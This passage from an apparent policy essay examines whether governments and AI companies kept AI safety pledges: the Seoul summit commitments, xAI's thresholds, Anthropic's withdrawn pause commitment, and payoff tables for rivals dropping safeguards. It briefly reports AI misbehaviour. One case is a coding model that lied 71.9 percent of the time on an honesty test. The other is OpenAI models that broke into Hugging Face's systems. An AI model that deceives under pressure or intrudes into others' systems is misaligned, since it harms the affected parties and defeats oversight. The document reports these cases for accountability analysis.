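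Some of the progress also wasn't due to the plan. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, began as a pilot under Biden's order in January 2024. By August 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. An agency with a working programme and outside partners can keep the programme running after a president cancels the order that launched it, and counting met deadlines misses this kind of success.

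### How many of these targets are about safety

Most of the numerical targets in these strategies concern money, computing power, industrial growth or the use of AI. Such targets can be worthwhile, but meeting them does not show whether AI is safe. A firm counts towards the EU's 75 percent adoption target whether it uses AI carefully or recklessly, and a government rushing to meet such a target has a reason to overlook reckless use.

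Of the plans with a published count of safety tasks, the 2023 American order has the most. Stanford classified 23 of the order's 150 requirements, or 15 percent, under safety standards and testing, the security of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. None of the five European targets for investment, funding and adoption concerns safety, since the EU regulates AI risks mainly by law. China's 2017 plan includes a goal of being able to assess and control AI safety by 2025, but no measure of that ability. Britain's plan includes continued support for the government's AI safety institute, but no specific result that the institute must achieve. The 2025 American plan recommends model evaluations, research on making AI systems more robust, and biosecurity measures, all without dates.

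None of these strategies sets a safety target, in the sense of a stated level of risk that a government must reach by a stated date. They set safety tasks instead, such as writing a standard or assessing a threat. Governments have good reason for this, because nobody yet knows how to measure most of the risks well enough to promise a level. Governments face the same difficulty when they make joint pledges at summits.

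Safety tasks are also harder for outsiders to check than most others, even when they have deadlines. Biden's order set deadlines for 90 percent of the requirements in its safety section, compared with 50 percent in its sections on workers and privacy. Agencies had to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, but the Department of Homeland Security did not publish the details. Stanford's researchers accepted that disclosure could threaten national security, and that even listing the agencies that missed the deadline might reveal which were unprepared.

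It is also unclear whether the government has acted on a biosecurity recommendation in the 2025 plan. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the plan called for stronger enforcement of screening and a way for the companies to share information about suspicious customers. By August 2026 the Wilson Center had found no public evidence of either, although screening rules from 2024 still applied to federally funded research. It noted that some of the work might be secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether secret work is finished or was never started unless someone with clearance checks it and publishes the conclusion.

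## What happens to summit pledges between summits

A summit pledge is made at a meeting that ends within a day or two, whereas a national strategy belongs to a government that will usually still exist when the deadline arrives. Governments and AI companies have met at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The main host changed each time, and no permanent staff tracked the pledges made at the previous summit.

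Two of the pledges made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Most of the companies published something, but the governments announced no thresholds.

### Drafting and signature

Summit negotiators work to a fixed deadline, and every signatory has to accept the text. When they disagree, weakening a verb is quicker than resolving the dispute. In Seoul, governments agreed on three documents in two days (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

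The threshold pledge is weakly worded. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. If one country had circulated a draft in January 2025 and the others had ignored it, the ministers could still have claimed they had kept the pledge. They also didn't assign the first draft to any government or agency.

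As with OpenAI's promise of computing power, the public heard a larger promise than the written pledge contained. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said in its press release that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

The companies' pledge was firmer. Each company had to set risk thresholds, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them.

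Signing a pledge brings immediate publicity, and a new pledge can draw attention away from an old one. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were therefore enough, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The institute published pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models later that year, so it did eventually get at least some of the access. But the Seoul commitments do not report whether companies had kept the earlier promise, and they commit companies only to considering the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

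### The handover

The leaders at Seoul ended their declaration by looking forward to "our third gathering" in France, according to the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The closing paragraph does not list any unfinished work for the French hosts.

Several of the leaders responsible for the Seoul pledges had lost power by the time of the Paris summit. Britain's Conservative government lost an election six weeks after Seoul, South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before Paris. France had signed the ministers' statement, so it shared responsibility for the threshold pledge, but it had not led the negotiations and had its own plans. It called its meeting the AI Action Summit, a change from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

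No government published a list of which companies had met their deadline either. The UK government's page for the company commitments records one update, on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The update added four signatories, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025), but no results.

### Which companies published a framework

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a full framework by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published theirs before signing, Google only four days before. Naver, a South Korean internet company, followed in June 2024. The other five (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon) all published in the last eight days. This timing suggests that the date mattered, and that without the pledge these five would not have written their frameworks by then.

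*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists what each signatory has published. The table combines the December 2025 version of that list with the publication dates.

| What the company published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft by the deadline and a finished framework six months later | xAI |
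| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks by December, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not. It is unclear whether the deadline applied to companies that joined three days before it.

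Two of the original signatories had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found none from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

Several of the missing companies could argue that they had nothing to publish, because the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and theirs are weaker. But they knew what they were building when they signed, and Naver and G42 published frameworks without leading the field. Zhipu could also point to a separate set of safety commitments that Chinese companies have made at home. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these strongly similar to the Seoul ones, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. But Zhipu could follow them without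 publishing the document it promised in Seoul.

Of the original signatories, 56 percent met the deadline with full frameworks, or 63 percent if xAI's draft counts. That is close to the 61 percent of companies that reported meeting their emissions targets for 2020, but it is a poor result by comparison because writing a document is much easier than cutting emissions.

### What the frameworks contain

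METR records whether a suitable document exists, and it warns that listing one is not an endorsement. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, also judged the documents' contents. On 19 February 2025 it announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. One of the ten was Meta, which had published a framework a week before the deadline. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company.

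By that standard, only six companies, or 38 percent, kept the promise. Letter grades depend on the grader's opinion of what makes a good framework, but the companies promised specific contents, so counting documents alone overstates compliance.

The frameworks' contents support the stricter view. METR examined the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three. The Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, so leaving out capability thresholds did not necessarily break the promise. But every signatory had also made a pause commitment, and a framework with no conditions for halting development does not show when the company would pause.

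*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting the best practice of every competitor would get 51 percent, almost triple the median. Most companies could therefore have scored much higher by using practices that already existed.

### xAI's draft and its replacements

On the day of the deadline, Elon Musk's AI company xAI published an eight-page draft (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model that xAI had released or was working on. It had placeholders instead of thresholds. The limit for a test of practical virology skills was "X%", with 15 percent given as an example. The best language models already scored 35.4 percent, so a 15 percent limit would have required safeguards that made the model refuse or fail many of the questions.

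xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed that 10 May had passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July the company released its Grok 4 model without any safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, with two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The draft had also suggested limits for tests of hacking skill and of how much a model values power. The finished version set no limits for either, though xAI said it planned to add more thresholds. The biology and chemistry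 test is internal to xAI, so outsiders can't repeat it.

Outsiders could check the limit on lying, and they soon found a breach. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project's publication, reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The threshold as written has no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

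This was still some progress, because an outsider could show that xAI had exceeded the number it committed to, which was impossible when the limit was a placeholder, "X%". But publishing the number did not stop the release. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

xAI was more punctual when a law was involved. On 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, xAI issued a new framework with a statement that it complied with that law. xAI issued another in June 2026, as European enforcement approached. Revising a framework is easier than writing the first one, so the comparison with the Seoul deadline is not quite fair. Still, xAI delivered a placeholder for the voluntary deadline and a complete document for the legal one.

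### The governments' thresholds

About sixty countries signed the closing statement of the Paris summit. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both joined the threshold pledge in Seoul, did not. The countries that signed praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not set any thresholds or explain what had happened to the proposals they had hoped to develop.

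The threshold pledge is therefore a disappeared target. The public had been told to expect shared thresholds, and none came. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, and the pledge was worded loosely enough that this might count as success.

The French hosts of the Paris summit kept two of the three themes in the Seoul ministers' statement, innovation and inclusivity, but not safety. They gave much of their attention to access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. The ministers in Seoul had already encouraged companies to build models and data centres that use less energy, so the hosts were changing the emphasis among existing promises.

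The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi went further in the same direction. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed its declaration, along with more than eighty other countries and international organisations. AI companies made new voluntary commitments there to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. The testing commitment also has a precedent in Seoul, where ministers had recognised a need for test methods that take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity". India has an obvious interest in such testing because it has hundreds of languages. A new host can thus revive an old pledge that suits it, but neither France nor India took up the thresholds.

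Companies now set their own thresholds under both European Union and California rules, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted common ones. According to METR, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

### Two pledges with a standing body

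In the statement that contains the threshold pledge, the ministers also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI risk, due before the Paris summit. The pledge and the report make an unusually close comparison because the signatories, day and deadline were the same. The report came out in January 2025, twelve days before the summit.

Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley Park. Its chair was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its secretariat, at the UK's AI Safety Institute, stayed in place when the British government changed and the summit moved to France. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared before the New Delhi summit. According to Gallagher, more than 100 experts from 30 countries guided it, and it found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although evidence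 that the frameworks work remained uncertain. So the report has also become a way to follow up on the companies' pledge, which the summits did not do.

The report was better organised than the effort to set shared thresholds, but it was also an easier task. Bengio's team could finish it without any government changing its policy, and experts who disagreed could record their disagreement. Shared thresholds would have required governments to agree on how much danger is too much, knowing that the answer might restrict their own companies. A secretariat could have produced a draft, but the United States might still have rejected it.

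The second example is a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries with a large permanent staff in Paris, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Because every company gets the same questions, readers can compare the answers much more easily than they can compare frameworks that each company has designed for itself.

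But a permanent staff has not persuaded every company to take part. The Future of Life Institute checked which of nine companies had submitted a report by June 2026. The table shows the six based in G7 countries.

| Company | Seoul safety framework | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Submitted |
| OpenAI | Published | Submitted |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Submitted |
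| Meta | Published | None |
| xAI | Published | None |
| Mistral | None | None |

Five of the six companies had published the Seoul document, which no standing body was collecting, but only three had sent a Hiroshima report to the OECD. This suggests that having a secretariat is not the main reason companies keep promises. The most likely explanation is that the companies had signed the Seoul commitments by name and accepted a deadline, whereas they were only invited to file a Hiroshima report. By June 2026, some of them also had legal reasons to keep a published framework.

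### Whether a permanent secretariat would help

The G20 has no permanent secretariat either, yet its members average about 70 percent in the Toronto researchers' scores, which include partial credit. The previous, current and next hosts work together as a "troika", which gives the G20 some continuity, and outsiders score some of its promises after every summit. Both arrangements cost less than a new international organisation, and the AI summits could copy them.

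A secretariat therefore explains only part of the difference between the pledges. It helps most when its own staff can do the work, as with the scientific report, or when the problem is that nobody collects the results. It has much less influence over a company that would rather not answer. A standing body makes people more likely to notice a missed pledge, but it does little to change how much effort and money the pledge takes to deliver or how much the pledger loses by missing it, so a demanding pledge may need penalties too.

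Even a small office could have tracked the Seoul company commitments by listing the sixteen companies on 10 February 2025, with a link to each one's safety framework or a blank if it had none. METR and the Midas Project did roughly that without being asked, but an official body could also have asked Mistral and Zhipu for an explanation and put their replies on the agenda in New Delhi. It could also have circulated a first draft of the thresholds in the autumn of 2024 and recorded which governments objected. The governments might still have failed to agree, but the public would have known that they had tried and which of them had objected.

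## When keeping a promise depends on rivals

A company that keeps a costly safety promise while its competitors make none pays for the safeguard and may also lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that releases a similar model sooner. In the model of *A*, *C*, *p* and *L*, the cost of delivering (*C*) therefore depends on what other companies do. A company may promise sincerely because it expects its rivals to follow, and find two years later that they haven't. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026.

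### Two companies and one safeguard

Suppose two AI companies, Ash and Birch, would each earn $100 million from their next models if neither paid for a safeguard and nothing went wrong. The safeguard costs each company $20 million. If only one company drops it, that company releases first and takes $40 million of business from the other. For each company that drops the safeguard, Ash and Birch also each lose an expected $30 million through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. Each cell below gives Ash's profit, then Birch's, in millions of dollars.

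| | Birch keeps its safeguard | Birch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps its safeguard | 80, 80 | 10, 110 |
| Ash drops it | 110, 10 | 40, 40 |

Ash earns 30 more by dropping the safeguard whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. Both therefore drop it and earn 40, although they would have earned 80 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only Ash keeps its safeguard, Ash earns 30 less than if both drop it, and Birch earns 70 more.

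A conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if something else happens, can change Birch's choice. Suppose Ash promises to keep its safeguard as long as an inspector confirms that Birch has kept its own. If the inspector reports before either company releases its model, Birch can no longer earn 110. It can keep the safeguard and earn 80, or drop it and earn 40.

Slow inspections weaken this incentive. If the profits are quarterly and the inspector needs one quarter to notice cheating, Birch gains 30 in that quarter and loses 40 in every later one, so cheating is still a bad idea for a company that expects to last. But if one quarter's head start would let Birch take over the market for good, nothing Ash does afterwards can deter it, so the inspection has to come before the release.

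Now suppose the danger is so great that one careless company can cause most of the damage. Both companies face expected damage of 90 if one drops a safeguard and 100 if both do. The other numbers stay the same.

| | Birch keeps its safeguard | Birch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps its safeguard | 80, 80 | −50, 50 |
| Ash drops it | 50, −50 | 0, 0 |

Ash does best to keep its safeguard if Birch keeps its own, and to drop it if Birch does. If Birch has dropped its safeguard, a second dropped safeguard adds little danger, and keeping it would cost Ash business. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither company wants to cheat, but each may fear that the other will.

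If *q* is the chance that Birch keeps its safeguard, Ash can expect 80*q* − 50(1 − *q*) from keeping its own and 50*q* from dropping it. Ash does better by keeping its safeguard if *q* is above 0.625. Verification helps by reassuring Ash that Birch is keeping its safeguard, without a threat. Reassurance is harder to get when there are more companies. If five rivals each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping their safeguards, the chance that all five do is 59 percent.

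Both examples count only the companies' profits. The public would bear much of the damage from a dangerous model, so an arrangement that suits every company could still be too risky for everyone else.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could comply with the safety procedures for them. If tests suggested that a model was close to the next level of danger and the safeguards weren't ready, staff would stop training it. If the model had already passed that level, they would lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

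Anthropic ruled out competition as an excuse in almost all cases. It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

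In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. The company still promised to pause training if it lacked the required security, and to withdraw a released model if it couldn't make it safe enough. But a new footnote said that if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, as with the second dropped safeguard in the stag hunt. If it did lower them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

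The new footnote was easy to miss because Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 didn't list it among the eleven notable changes. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The policy influenced Anthropic's work even without a pause. Anthropic reported that, to comply, it developed more accurate filters for dangerous chemical and biological content. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because a team that can delay a product launch usually gets the resources it needs.

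### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

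Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that its thresholds would persuade competitors and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. The research institute RAND considers the security standard it has described for stopping the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by setting easy requirements for the future safeguards, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

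Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the reasoning further in a blog post. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters for dangerous content, access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of model weights. Stronger security against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

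The company also introduced public safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. If it cites the risks other developers pose as part of its reason for going ahead, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs in the report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

An appendix to the new policy keeps some duties to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as ones that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons. The old commitment applied at every threshold that required new safeguards. The table compares the two policies for a model that Anthropic can't yet make safe enough.

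| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026), highly capable models only |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All who have or will soon have one can make a strong safety argument | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| One has passed or will soon pass the threshold with weak safeguards | May lower its own requirements | No duty to delay |
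| It can't tell | Pause | No duty to delay |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it did not commit to delaying a model while it does so.

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix. This commitment is hard to break, since a company can consider a pause and decide against it. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

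### A threshold met and a pause announced

The new rules soon became relevant. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this judgment on its expectations for future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. METR had already said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

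Version 2.0 of the policy had a similar threshold, for AI progress at twice its usual speed. Anthropic expected then that crossing it would call for security against state-level hackers, and the company would have had to pause if it couldn't provide the required security. Under the current policy, whether Anthropic must delay depends on its rivals. It needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it is clearly ahead, but it can proceed if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications".

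On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so, so competition evidently hadn't made pausing impossible.

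But a voluntary pause on general release is weaker than the old commitment, which also covered training. A company that chooses when a pause starts can also choose when it ends, and outsiders have no published condition for judging the decision. A company also gives up less by pausing when it has just released a new model, as Anthropic had earlier that month.

### Objections to the removal

Many people felt misled. Williams and Freund note that the 2024 footnote made all of Anthropic's safeguard commitments conditional in principle, but that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and didn't correct it. The missing entry in the change log and the opening of version 2.2 support this criticism. Anthropic did publish the footnote, so careful readers could find it. But a company that wants credit for a promise should state its main exception as prominently as the promise, because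 otherwise it gets a larger *A* than it has earned.

Williams and Freund also expect that removing the promise will make risky releases more likely. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high but releases the model anyway is unlikely to cause the same reaction. Removing the promise therefore lowers *L*. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because it would have cost the company money. Williams and Freund are less worried about losing this warning than other critics are, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The November announcement suggests that they were too pessimistic about that.

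Other companies might weaken their commitments and cite Anthropic's example. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many modelled on it. Williams and Freund fear that some will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also argue that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

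Despite these concerns, Williams and Freund came to view the update more favourably. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could openly drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which they think is better than keeping a promise it wouldn't follow in practice.

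They are right that openly revising a promise is better than quietly evading it. An organisation that admits it won't keep a promise lets governments and customers plan for that, whereas a false promise may persuade lawmakers that they needn't act. But this defence depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused, and companies can easily make such predictions about themselves whenever a promise becomes inconvenient.

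### Whether competition justified dropping the promise

In both payoff tables, a company that keeps its safeguard while its rival drops one does worse than if it had dropped its own too. Competition is therefore a good argument for promising to pause only under certain conditions, rather than regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's promise had been conditional since October 2024. The company could lower its requirements if a careless competitor caught up, and by its own account this had not happened by February 2026.

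Version 3.0 is conditional too, but Anthropic reversed the default. Before, it had to pause unless it had reason to use the exception. Now it may proceed unless it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. The biggest difference arises when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, as in the last row of the table. That will be common, because AI companies keep their models and security secret. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether one of the conditions applies.

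In the stag hunt, it makes sense for a company to go ahead if it is less than 62.5 percent confident that its rival will hold back. But if all the companies are this unsure and follow the same rule, they all go ahead, even when each would have held back had it known that the others would. This uncertainty is a reason to build ways of checking on rivals, and the old default gave Anthropic a stronger incentive to build them.

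Anthropic's other reasons are better arguments for changing the policy. If a required safeguard can't be built without a government's help, a promise to wait for it could mean stopping indefinitely, even with no competitors. And a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has a motive to decide that it hasn't. A conditional promise doesn't remove that motive, since the company also judges whether it is in the lead.

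Anthropic had a fourth option besides the three that Williams and Freund describe. It could have kept pausing as the default, limited each pause to a fixed period such as 90 days, and let an outside reviewer with access to confidential evidence decide whether a rival's conduct justified an exception. This would have burdened Anthropic much less than an indefinite pause, but it would have required rivals to share some evidence, which Anthropic could not have forced them to do.

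### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took other developers into account in the frameworks they published in 2025, in very different ways.

| Company and document | How rivals affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | It may lower them if it confirms that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. |
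| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | It has no separate clause, but its most serious risk category covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. |

OpenAI's clause is the most useful of these because it has a trigger, a duty to tell the public, and a minimum level of safeguards. Two companies that each promised to stay safer than the other could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But the minimum is only slightly above the level of the least careful developer, which might have hardly any safeguards. OpenAI added the clause six months after Anthropic's footnote, which fits the worry that companies copy each other's exceptions, though OpenAI may have had the idea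 independently.

Google DeepMind's wording is much harder to apply. It doesn't specify how many developers must act or what the company would do if they didn't, so outsiders could rarely show that the company had misused the clause.

Meta's approach has the least visible effect. Once a competitor's model can help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so the same model can move into a lower risk category without Meta changing anything. Anthropic prevented this in 2023 by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline level of risk. In its July 2026 policy, it still assesses some biological and chemical dangers against a baseline world that has only the AI models of 2023. A rival therefore can't make Anthropic's model look less dangerous, but it can affect what Anthropic has to do about the danger.

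All four companies judge for themselves whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, so none of their promises is the kind of *verified* conditional commitment that solves the dilemma between Ash and Birch.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees were asking for a way for each developer to know that the others had slowed down too, which is the missing part of a conditional commitment.

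Amodei called for a slowdown that September. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while the United States kept its limits on exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. They gave up little by doing so, but their support suggests they may see the situation as a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if sure the others would too.

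*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay in which Amodei announced the release pause, also outlines a law. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In October, Anthropic had set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a similar policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

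A law would solve much of the problem among American companies, because a company would have to break the law to gain by dropping the required safeguards. But it would not bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company were six months behind and didn't wait, two American waits of 90 days would use up the lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants both coordination with China and continued export limits, although the limits may make China less willing to cooperate. He opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would persuade it.

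David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that bind its rivals, but that doesn't show that the rules are bad. Ash and Birch would each earn 80 instead of 40 if a law made them keep their safeguards, and the public would be safer as well.

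The criticism is stronger on the details. A waiting period would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, but audits and resident evaluators would cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a bill could do this by exempting them until their models reach a certain level of capability. An earlier draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, gives some reason for suspicion. Mowshowitz, who often argues for stricter AI safety rules, thought it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

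## Who checks whether a target is met

Ash could tie its safeguard to Birch's because an inspector could see what Birch was doing. Most AI promises have no such inspector. The public learns about them from the companies' own reports, from outsiders who score companies using public documents, and occasionally from third-party verification, in which a body independent of the company checks the evidence. These checkers differ in how much they can see and how much they publish. Both affect *p*, the chance that people notice a miss and attribute it to the company.

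### How checking raises *p*

A missed target damages a company's reputation only if somebody sees the evidence, recognises it as a miss and tells the public. *p* is therefore roughly the product of the probabilities of these three steps. The company in the earlier example would have to spend $40 million to keep its promise and would lose $200 million if people noticed a miss. The percentages below are invented.

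| Checker | Sees the evidence | Recognises a miss | Tells the public | *p* | Expected loss from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 100% | 90% | 10% | 9% | $18 million |
| An outsider with public documents | 20% | 80% | 100% | 16% | $32 million |
| An auditor who reports privately | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% | $16 million |
| An auditor who publishes | 90% | 90% | 100% | 81% | $162 million |

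The company meets the target only in the last case, because that is the only one in which missing it costs more than $40 million. The private auditor knows almost as much as the staff but adds no public pressure on the company. A private report can still help if board members read it and insist on changes.

It is often not enough for people inside a company to know about a problem. Duball cites New York Times reporting, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before those models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned of the warnings only after the break-in.

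### Experiments on monitoring

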